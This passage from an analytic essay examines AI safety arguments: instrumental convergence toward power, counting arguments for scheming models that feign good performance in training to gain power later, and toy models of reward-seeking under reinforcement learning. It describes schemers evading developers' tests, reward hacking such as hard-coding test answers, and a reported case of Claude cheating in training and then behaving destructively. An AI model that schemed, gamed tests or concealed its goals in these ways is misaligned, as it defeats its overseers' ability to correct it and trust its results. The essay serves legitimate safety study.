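Gallow denies that these biases amount to a drive for survival or power. An agent that likes to keep its options open may risk its life. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most two rounds and desires drawn from a bell curve, Sia plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time, because playing leads to more plans. More rounds would raise the figure. This seems absurd only because we expect Sia to want to live. Its desires are random, so worlds where it dies have the same average value as worlds where it survives.

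The biases can also conflict. Seizing power might give an agent more choices later, but it would also leave a lot to chance, because the plan would depend on how people responded. Gallow writes that he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. Similarly, an agent that wants to preserve its desires may see people as a threat to them, but people may also help it get what it wants. Even a real bias need not make an outcome likely. If you ask people to pick a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

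### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree. Some branch points are choices, others are chance events with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls these probabilities together a lottery. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

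Tarsney's random agent has a utility for each final outcome and maximises expected utility. The distribution of utilities must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities, and give complete indifference a probability of zero. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

A kind of power is weakly convergent if, in a choice between two positions, a random agent is at least as likely to take the one with more of it. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take that one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Tarsney compares positions in four ways:

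| The stronger position's lotteries | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Include all of the weaker position's, and more | Strict |
| Surround the weaker position's | Absolute |
| Include a relabelled copy of the weaker position's, and more | Weak |
| Surround a relabelled copy of the weaker position's | Strict |

A relabelled copy is made by swapping outcomes, just as rewards are swapped in the orbit theorems. One set of lotteries surrounds another if the agent can take any lottery in the smaller set and shift its probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the larger set. More money or computing power might have roughly this effect, by improving the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is.

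Survival fits the scheme too, because an agent usually has at least as much power alive as dead. A dead agent has only one lottery, whatever the world does without it, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. The same reasoning applies to free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Gallow warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is worth having, but only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that his results about inclusion and surrounding are elementary, but they usefully imply that an agent certain to prefer a stronger position will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

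### When power cannot be ranked

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither position includes all the possibilities of the other. Suppose a computer is about to pick one of three films at random, and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets the agent remove one film, leaving an even chance of the other two. The boost lets it raise one film's chance to 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. If the agent's favourite film has a utility of 1, its least favourite 0 and the other m, the veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost 0.6 + 0.2m, so the veto is better when m is above one third.

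This is the three-outcome case of Tarsney's proof that no convergent kind of power can rank every pair of positions. An agent that is easy to please (m close to 1) mainly wants to avoid the worst film, while one that is hard to please (m close to 0) mainly wants its favourite. If m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents take the veto. A population of mostly hard-to-please agents would take the boost, even if it treated all three films alike. Gallow's bell curves would give a definite probability, but only because they already fix how common each sort of agent is.

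The difficulty disappears for an agent that can have absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better, whatever the agent wants. Suppose the agent can try to grab the remote control and choose the film itself, but with probability p it fails and has to watch its least favourite. Trying is worth 1 − p, and leaving the pick to the computer is worth (1 + m)/3. The agent that is hardest to please will try if the risk of failure is below two thirds, and the easiest to please will try if it is below one third. Agents accept less risk when the alternative is better. If the computer picked the agent's favourite nine times in ten and its least favourite otherwise, no agent would accept a risk above one tenth.

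Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of dominating everyone else than about agents in a world like today's. Even the most powerful people today cannot control everything, and pursuing power is risky and rules out some alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

### The same tree in both models

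Now suppose the attempt to take the remote always succeeds. The agent can leave the pick to the computer, or take the remote and choose any of the three films. In Tarsney's model, leaving the pick to the computer gives the agent a single lottery, with a one-third chance of each film. Taking the remote lets the agent choose any possible lottery over the films, and these lotteries surround the computer's lottery. An agent with random goals therefore takes the remote with probability 1.

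Gallow's model treats watching a film that the computer picked and watching the same film after choosing it as different worlds, because Sia may enjoy a surprise. This gives six worlds, each with an independent random number for how much Sia values it. Sia leaves the pick to the computer if the average of the three numbers for the computer's picks exceeds the largest of the three for Sia's own choices. If the numbers are drawn from a bell curve, this happens about 19 per cent of the time, so Sia takes the remote about 81 per cent of the time. Three of Sia's four plans involve taking the remote, so the figure would be 75 per cent if every plan had a certain result. The other 6 percentage points or so come from the bias against leaving the result to chance.

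The bias therefore has the same direction in both models but differs in strength. If Sia cared only about which film it watched, both sides of the choice would involve the same three numbers. Their average could never exceed the largest of them, so Gallow's model would match Tarsney's. Gallow thinks real decisions are not like this. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world, and a model of the danger shouldn't rule that out in advance.

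Tarsney similarly considers that an agent might be averse to seeking power. He accepts that this would rule out absolute convergence, but suspects that random agents would still lean towards power, since an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. The film example supports him, but the bias can be very slight. If the agent has a single feeling about taking the remote, equally likely to be for or against, the probability of taking it falls towards one half as that feeling gets stronger. The size of the bias depends on how much agents care about their own conduct, which we can't learn from either model.

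An agent with a strong tendency to seek power would not necessarily disempower people, because in Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can sometimes gain power without others losing it. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. But one agent's power does limit another's when they want different things and refuse to defer. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

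### Does a capable agent have one set of goals?

Both models assume that the agent has a single set of goals and maximises expected utility for it. Thorstad notes that this may not be obvious, and Tarsney calls it a substantive assumption. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the usual defence, which comes from coherence theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. One axiom forbids cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Tarsney is sceptical that optimisation would turn every highly optimised agent into an expected-utility maximiser, even though one might expect it to eliminate agents that lose money this way.

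*Math for AI safety* adds that the classical picture assumes unlimited computation, since an agent would have to compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. We can also predict very little from coherence alone. Gallow proves that when different options lead to different worlds, as he thinks they do in real decisions, then for any given option there are infinitely many sets of desires that make it the best one. A perfectly coherent agent might therefore do anything, so the predictions in both models come from the assumptions about which desires are likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether a single utility function is the right description, because evolved agents such as people do not have one.

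Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a related objection based on trained models in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that pessimists tacitly assume models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his account, models acquire a vast range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they learn to predict. Later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out the means from the goal alone.

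One of his examples is an experiment in which Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, Claude became destructive in other ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions to invite cheating. A theory that derives a model's goals only from its rewards would not predict that the wording of an instruction could matter so much.

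Defenders of the convergence thesis replied that Amodei had misdescribed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent, as writing that the number of things a superintelligence wants "bears zero relevance to anything". Yudkowsky usually gives the example of a machine that wants only paperclips, because that is easier to explain than one that also wants staples and giant clocks. The two models support him on this point, since their utility functions can have any number of terms. In Tarsney's model, the risk an agent accepts depends on how much it still has to gain, so the agent that was easy to please accepted only half as much risk.

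Amodei's point about coherence is harder to answer. If a model adopts different personas in different circumstances, it may have no ranking that stays fixed from one choice to the next, in which case neither philosopher's calculation applies. Mowshowitz expects this to change, because he sees psychological complexity as a way of coping with limitations, which should disappear as the limitations do. Amodei also expects long-term coherence to increase as models learn to complete longer tasks, and thinks some of the coherent behaviour could be dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or simply have a power-hungry persona. But he does not think that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

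Steven Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) defends the assumption more fully for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AI that could run a company for years or invent a new science would have to find actions that random choice would almost never produce. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, an AI could do this only by imitating people or by being a consequentialist, meaning that it searches for actions that bring about the future it wants. In February 2026 he argued that language models got almost all their abilities from imitation, and that this explained why they weren't ruthless. But he thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so developers will eventually turn to consequentialism.

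To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences, as humanity did, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that only consequentialism could do this reliably for so long, and that the influence of the original human text would gradually fade.

In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so they may already depend less on imitation than Byrnes believes. This is a weak objection to his conclusion, because reinforcement learning is one of his main examples of how consequentialism arises. The reader's better point was that people invent things by pursuing goals, yet are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which evolved in people and which nobody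 yet knows how to build into an AI. The reader suggested that a model might acquire something similar by imitating people, and keep it as further training made the model more capable. Byrnes's argument holds only if the model would lose this trait during further training. His sealed box is a thought experiment, so it cannot show whether or how quickly this would happen in a real model.

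## Counting arguments for scheming and the choice of measure

The random agents in the last section were not trained. A real model is, and developers keep it only if it performs well. According to the counting argument for scheming, this does not remove most of the dangerous goals, because a system that wants power later has a reason to perform well now, whatever it wants the power for. Good performance therefore rules out hardly any of the possible schemers.

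*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out the argument most carefully. The argument resembles the theorems about permuted rewards, but it is much less clear what to count. One could count goals, the functions a network can compute, its parameter settings or the programs it might implement, and these choices give very different answers.

### The strict argument and the hazy one

Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within an episode, the stretch of time over which its behaviour earns reward. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes four sorts of model that would score well. The first values the coins. The second values something that almost always comes with them, such as round golden objects. The third values the reward itself. The fourth is a schemer, which might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collects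 coins because a high score helps it gain power later. A schemer also needs situational awareness, meaning it understands the process that is training it.

The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, goes like this:

1. Models that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can get high reward with a very wide range of long-term goals, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
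3. So there are more possible schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

In the usual story, a schemer performs well to stop training from changing its goal. The proviso in the second premise matters because scheming gains the model little if training changes its goal anyway, or if the model never gets a chance to use its power.

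Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument, because its last step follows only if training is about equally likely to select each individual model. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants is a poor guide. If we don't know his taste, we may be tempted to divide our probability among cuisines rather than restaurants. Training might likewise favour one class of models over another.

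Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. Assuming that scheming is a good strategy, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without some further reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of goals that would lead to the behaviour still matters. Carlsmith wouldn't argue in the same way that a model might be performing well to get its developers a pay rise, because only one rather peculiar goal would lead to that. He calls the argument "not especially principled" and suspects that he may find it persuasive partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

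Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human model that is aware of its situation and coherently pursues goals, after ordinary pre-training and RLHF on varied, long, real-world tasks. He says the number comes from his gut. It is as high as it is mainly because of the counting argument, which he thinks other arguments for scheming also rely on. For example, training might make the smallest change that would give a half-trained model full reward, and a goal that leads to scheming may be close by simply because there are so many such goals.

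Carlsmith lowers his estimate because scheming might not work and because training might select against it. Before a model understands its situation, training penalises any long-term goal that reduces its reward. Once the model understands its situation, a schemer has to work out that it should behave well and keep checking whether it is time to stop. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith supposes that this reasoning takes up 0.1 per cent of a model's computation, while a schemer's simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. These numbers favour the non-schemer, though he thinks both effects could be too small to affect the outcome of training.

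### The same count applied to ordinary learning

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied on their blog, AI Optimists, with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main objection is that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. A network that generalises must give fairly specific outputs on inputs it has never seen, whereas one that overfits, or memorises its training data, can give any output on them. There are more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning training should, other things equal, produce a network that overfits.

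For example, seven yes/no inputs give 2⁷ = 128 possible cases. A function assigns yes or no to each case, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a network learns the right output for 64 cases, 2⁶⁴ functions fit what it has learned, and they differ only on the 64 unseen cases. Exactly half of them are right on each unseen case, so their average accuracy there is 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Only about one in 220 billion of them gets at least 90 per cent of the unseen cases right.

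More data does not help, because even after training on 127 cases, two functions still fit, and they disagree about the last case. If all functions are equally likely, the outputs for some cases contain no information about the others, so learning from examples is impossible. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the same error in a common use of the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The theorems are correct, but the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems.

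Belrose and Pope apply the count to an experiment in which networks learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. About 10^430,000,000 functions fit those examples, and the share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The trained networks still generalised to new sums. By the same counting argument, wider networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more bad functions, but they usually generalise better.

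Bad solutions are not hard to find, either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an objective that also rewarded them for doing poorly on held-out examples. The networks were nearly perfect on their training data but scored under 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent, even though many of these bad networks were close to its path through the space of parameter settings.

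### Half a cube

Belrose and Pope trace the failure to the principle of indifference, which weights all possibilities equally, as the power-seeking theorems do. The probabilities it gives depend on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre. We know equally little about the cube's side length, face area and volume. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. A cube with a half-metre side has a face area of 1/4 of a square metre and a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so the probability is 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are.

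*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses an older puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord's endpoints, a point along a radius or the chord's midpoint at random. The essay concludes that "random" has no meaning until somebody specifies the sampling process. Specifying the process also solves the factory puzzle. If a worker sets the machine by spinning a dial marked in side lengths, the answer is 1/2.

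Belrose and Pope go further and reject the principle. They write that it holds for dice only because people build dice that way. Carlsmith replies that people reason in much the same way about things nobody designed to be random. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and there is no other evidence, it is very tempting to give each of them roughly a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. He wants an explanation of why this is sensible if the hazy counting argument is not. One possible answer is that everybody agrees on how to count townspeople but not on how to count possible AI systems.

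### Counting parameter settings

Neural networks have something like the worker's dial. Developers start training from random parameters drawn from a distribution they choose, so one can ask, without appealing to indifference, how often random parameters produce a given function.

The smallest network shows how much this changes. It has two inputs, each +1 for yes or −1 for no. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number and outputs yes if the total is positive. There are 16 functions of two yes/no inputs. If the two weights and the third number are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the probabilities are:

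| Type of function | How many | Probability of each if all functions are equally likely | Probability of each with random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores at least one input | 6 | 6.25% | 10.8% |
| "Both", "either" and their variants | 8 | 6.25% | 4.4% |
| "Exactly one" and its opposite | 2 | 6.25% | 0% |

Suppose the training data cover three of the four combinations of inputs. The correct output is yes when only the first input is yes, and no when only the second is yes or neither is. Two functions fit these data, "copy the first input" and "the first but not the second", and they differ only when both inputs are yes. If we count functions, the two are equally likely. But if we draw random parameters until a network fits the data, it will copy the first input 71 per cent of the time. This preference for the simpler rule comes entirely from how parameters map to functions.

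Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported a much stronger version of this effect in 2018, using small networks with seven yes/no inputs. Simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly contain no repeats. In 2020, Chris Mingard and colleagues compared this kind of sampling with real training and found that training reached particular functions about as often as if it had picked at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. Carlsmith mentions this work as possible evidence that training favours simple functions, though he had not looked into it in depth.

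In 2025 Adam Scherlis and Belrose published a method for estimating the local volume of a trained network, which is the size of the surrounding region of parameter space where networks behave similarly. They found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well. This supports the view that networks generalise mainly because simple functions take up more of the parameter space and training lands in larger regions more often. The evidence comes mostly from small models, and the method often gives only a lower bound on the volume.

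Nobody has made the corresponding comparison for scheming. It would require a network known to scheme, and one would not be enough, because the probability of scheming depends on the total volume of all the regions that contain schemers. A schemer and an honest model may also behave identically on every input researchers can safely test, so a measurement based on similar behaviour could put both in the same region.

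### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic whose earlier version of the argument Carlsmith cites, agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said the arguments he favours had never been about functions. He thinks the count should be over algorithms, with more weight on simpler ones. He gave the example of data points along a straight line. A huge number of programs draw the same line, because one can take the shortest and add comments or other idle code, though there may seem to be only one way to implement the line and many ways to memorise the points.

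In the seven-input example, suppose we count all 300-bit programs, and that a program ignores any bits after its instructions end. If the right rule takes 40 bits, the other 260 can be anything, so 2²⁶⁰ programs implement it. A lookup table needs 128 bits for its entries and, say, 20 for instructions, so 2¹⁵² programs implement any given table. With 64 training cases, 2⁶⁴ tables fit the data, and 2²¹⁶ programs implement them. The rule therefore has 2⁴⁴ times the weight of all the tables combined, or about 18 trillion to one. With only ten training cases, 2¹¹⁸ tables fit, and together they outweigh the rule by about a thousand to one. The count correctly predicts that learning works when there is enough data.

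Belrose objected that this measure has little to do with neural networks, because training adjusts the parameters of a circuit of fixed size rather than searching through programs of varying length. She also denied that it was a form of indifference, since it gives short programs exponentially more weight. Hubinger answered that the weights follow from treating every bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both have a point, because equal weights under one description are very unequal under another, as with the cube.

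A count that allows for generalisation might still favour schemers. In another rough calculation, Carlsmith supposes that a model knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become its goal, so 50 bits are enough to specify one. If each parameter stores one bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. He concludes that simplicity gives schemers very little advantage.

In a count of programs, however, 50 bits matter enormously. Suppose that one label gives a non-schemer with high reward and all the others give schemers. Schemers then outnumber non-schemers by about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion, to one. Now suppose that a schemer also needs b bits of extra instructions, for working out that it should behave well and when it should stop. Each extra bit halves its weight, so the odds become

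$$\frac{\text{weight of schemers}}{\text{weight of non-schemers}}\approx 2^{\,50-b}$$

The odds are about a thousand to one in favour of scheming if b is 40, and about a thousand to one against if b is 60. The two values of b differ by only 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text.

Nobody can measure the complexity of a network's reasoning that precisely, and there is no single correct value to measure, because the length of a program depends on the language. Carlsmith notes that theorists often disregard this, reasoning that changing the language adds only a constant, but he isn't sure when such constants matter. Here, a 20-bit constant would reverse the answer if it applied only to the extra instructions.

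It is also debatable whether those instructions make a schemer's program longer than a non-schemer's. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader argued that anyone asking about powerful AI has already assumed a system that can plan and deceive, so the machinery is present whether or not the system schemes, and b may be close to zero. The same reader accepted that scheming still takes more computing time, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. A count based only on program length omits that extra time.

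### Are there goals to count?

The formula assumes that a network stores its goal in a particular place and that one could change the goal without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope call the underlying view goal realism. They discuss it because the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. In the cube factory, that would be the dial. If goals explain behaviour, Huemer's restriction would allow counting goals but not behaviours, and the comparison with overfitting would fail.

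Belrose and Pope think a network learns a collection of context-dependent habits, and that people then describe some patterns in its behaviour as goals. They accept neither Huemer's proposal nor goal realism. A separate slot for goals would also be inefficient, since the rest of the network would have to keep information and skills for goals the network didn't have.

They argue that even an explicit objective inside a system might not work as its goal. Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans, it would probably find one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate. This is overoptimisation of a proxy, and it does harm without any coherent plan. They see no reason to expect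 the system to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery.

Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. Somebody who buys a flight to New York has the aim of going there in mind and knows how the ticket helps. If AI systems pursue goals in this way, it matters little how philosophers analyse the word "goal". He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weaker sense.

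This affects how to read the two sides' numbers. Belrose and Pope give a probability of 0.1 per cent or less that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems. Carlsmith's 25 per cent applies only to models that already pursue goals coherently and understand their situation. Doubts about inner goals are mainly a reason to expect fewer models to meet his condition, so someone with those doubts could accept his figure and still think scheming unlikely overall.

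### What the failure of one count implies about another

Carlsmith answers the comparison with overfitting by returning to Bob. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican and one Indian, and also a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob spent his free time playing golf. Anyone who guessed the cinema because cinemas are the most numerous was wrong, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about the restaurant much. Similarly, he thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone knew how networks behave. The fact that networks generalise doesn't show that every estimate made in the same way is worthless.

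He accepts that the bias that prevents overfitting could also make scheming less likely, but somebody would have to identify that bias. It can't just be a preference for models that behave consistently, because a schemer consistently pursues the same goal during and after training. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, which raises the question of whether schemers are simpler than other models.

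Belrose and Pope do suggest some relevant biases. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. These biases are better evidence than any count because they concern how networks learn. The point about depth is somewhat weaker now that reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer.

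Another reply to Belrose and Pope is that overfitting is rare today because people spent years finding ways to avoid it. Someone training the first networks would have been right to expect overfitting, and developers may now be in the same position with scheming. This is partly right, because the architectures and training methods that generalise well are the result of a long search. But Valle-Pérez's networks favoured simple functions before any training, and Goldstein's team had to reward wrong answers to get networks that generalised so badly. This suggests that much of the tendency to generalise comes with the networks and doesn't depend on later fixes.

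The reply is stronger as a warning about testing. A developer can detect overfitting by testing the network on held-out examples, then change the method and try again. A schemer would try to pass such a test, so the developer might not learn that anything was wrong.

Goals can also generalise better than a count suggests. In the CoinRun experiment described earlier, the agent ran to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The agent learned to seek the coin, even though a vast number of strange goals would still have fitted the training data. The result is less reassuring about a system capable of scheming, because such a system could collect the coin in every episode while wanting something else.

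### What each measure supports

| What is counted | Prediction about learning | Prediction about scheming | Can anyone estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, weighted equally | Accuracy no better than guessing, which is false | None worth trusting | Yes, exactly in small cases |
| Parameter settings, weighted as at the start of training | Simple functions are common, which fits the evidence | Unknown | Partly, in regions around known networks |
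| Programs, weighted by length | Short rules win, given enough data | Depends on a few bits | No, except in toy cases |
| Goals, weighted equally | None | Almost every high-scoring model schemes | Only after someone has listed the goals |

Counting goals gives by far the most alarming answer and has the weakest connection to training. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so it needs a measure rather than a count. Counting parameter settings has the closest connection to training, but it has not yet given an answer about scheming.

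In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a reader argued that friendly goals will be a tiny fraction of almost any space of possibilities unless someone builds very specific information into the weights. If so, the choice of measure would hardly matter. The author replied that evolution gives animals legs quite reliably, even though hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Gyges makes a similar point about creationists who calculate that a working protein is too rare to arise by chance. Evolution modifies proteins that already work instead of assembling them from scratch. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent alike.

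These examples show that an outcome isn't unlikely just because it is rare among the possibilities, but they involve selection for the rare outcome, as when animals evolved legs because legs helped them survive. Honest motives may not help a model score higher than a schemer, in which case selecting for high scores would not favour the honest model.

Carlsmith's most optimistic calculation has the same limitation. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal that gets high reward. If each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. However, a step helps only if it rules out more schemers than non-schemers. If schemers score just as well at every step, the odds after a million steps are still 2¹⁰⁰ to one. In general,

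$$\text{odds of scheming after training}=\text{odds from the count}\times\frac{\text{chance that training keeps a given schemer}}{\text{chance that it keeps a given non-schemer}}$$

where each chance is an average over the models in its class, weighted by the chosen measure. Changing the measure changes both factors, and the errors cancel only if one also knows the second factor under the new measure. Carlsmith's estimate that scheming takes up 0.1 per cent of a model's computation is in effect a guess about that factor. A model of how training strengthens or weakens particular traits could replace the guess, and might make the count unnecessary.

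A count whose measure is stated can support a conditional claim, such as "if training picks among high-scoring goals at random, it will almost certainly produce a schemer". It can also show that good behaviour in training doesn't prove good motives, and it justifies looking for schemers. It doesn't justify a 25 per cent probability of scheming, which Carlsmith never claimed to derive from a count, and the failure of the count over functions doesn't justify 0.1 per cent.

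## Models of which traits reinforcement learning selects

The odds that a model has a trait after training depend on how common the trait was beforehand and how strongly training favours it. Carlsmith could only guess how strongly training favours scheming. A popular verbal argument holds that training strongly favours reward-seeking. Thinking about what the grader wants helps with almost any graded task, so enough reinforcement learning should produce a model that habitually does so and tries to please the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that training has more occasions to reinforce patterns of thought that apply widely. It adds that training may favour plain reward-seekers over schemers, because scheming requires extra reasoning that training never uses.

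This argument implies that reward-seeking has an advantage, but not that the advantage is big enough for it to spread. A model can also learn which actions work without thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* points out that, in the extreme case, it could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment. Researchers have recently built several toy models to work out when reward-seeking would spread anyway.

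### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses four cases to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking here means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. In a well-known experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles and collect points instead of finishing the race. It was hacking its reward but not seeking reward, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might see that it could pass the tests by hard-coding the expected answers, but decide against it because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it. If it decides the trick will work and uses it, it is doing both. A model that solves the problem without thinking about the grade is doing neither.

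Meinke worries that a well-behaved reward-seeker might start misbehaving as soon as it expected no grader, or one it could fool. The theorems about hackable rewards can't capture this danger, because they compare policies only by their scores, not by the reasoning behind them.

### How quickly a rare habit spreads

*Physics of RL* starts from what it calls the simplest hypothesis, the behavioural selection model. In this model, a pattern of thought becomes more common during training to the extent that it leads to reinforced behaviour. The outcome also depends on how common each pattern was at the start. Under this model, we can predict a network's behaviour as if it contained a separate component for each motive, whether or not it does.

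*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that multiplying each pattern's share by its success, then rescaling the shares to add up to one, is algebraically identical to Bayesian updating. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in one attempt out of 1,000, and succeeds in 60 per cent of those attempts and 50 per cent of the others. Developers keep only the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them perfectly. Each round multiplies the odds of the habit by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so the habit reaches half of all attempts after 38 rounds.

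Reinforcement learning usually makes many small adjustments instead, and there is more than one way to write them down. Let p be the habit's share of attempts and Δ the difference in success rates, here 0.1. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, the log-odds of the habit grow at the rate Δ:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\Delta$$

The log-odds start at −6.9 and have to reach zero, which takes 69 units of time.

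The other obvious rule is plain policy gradient, which changes a parameter in proportion to its effect on average reward. If the parameter is the log-odds themselves, the rule becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

The extra factor appears because a small change in the log-odds of a rare habit hardly changes how often the habit occurs, and therefore hardly changes the average reward. Solving the equation gives the time to reach one half from a starting share p₀:

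$$T=\frac{1}{\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

For a starting share of 0.1 per cent, this is about 10,000 units. Other starting points give:

| Starting share | Replicator dynamics | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 130 |
| 1% | 46 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 138 | 10 million |

The size of a time unit depends on the learning rate, so the entries in a row are hard to compare directly, and the growth within each column is more informative. Making the habit ten times rarer adds 23 units under replicator dynamics, but under plain policy gradient it eventually multiplies the time by ten. "Training favours whatever earns reward" is true of both rules. In a long training run, though, almost any useful habit will eventually matter under replicator dynamics, while under plain policy gradient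 a sufficiently rare one will in practice stay too rare to matter.

It isn't obvious which rule is closer to language model training. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* notes that some versions of policy gradient take the replicator form. Practical training methods rescale their updates, and no single parameter of a large network controls whether it thinks about its grader.

### Habits that earn the same reward

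The choice of rule also matters when two patterns of thought are equally successful. The research group Geodesic built a toy model with three patterns: an ineffective one that usually fails, and an aligned and a misaligned one that solve the training tasks equally often. The aligned pattern still works outside training, but the misaligned one doesn't.

Each pattern has its own parameter, which plain policy gradient changes in proportion to the pattern's current probability times its advantage (how far its reward exceeds the average). The aligned and misaligned patterns have the same advantage, so the more common one gets the larger update. Geodesic proves that the ratio between them keeps growing and calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

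Suppose 10 per cent of a model's attempts are initially aligned, 5 per cent are misaligned and 85 per cent are ineffective. Aligned and misaligned attempts always succeed, and ineffective ones always fail. By the time the model succeeds in 99 per cent of attempts, the ratio of aligned to misaligned attempts has grown from 2 to about 21. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio would still be 2, because kinds of attempt with equal rewards grow at the same rate. The rich-get-richer effect therefore comes from the update rule, not the reward.

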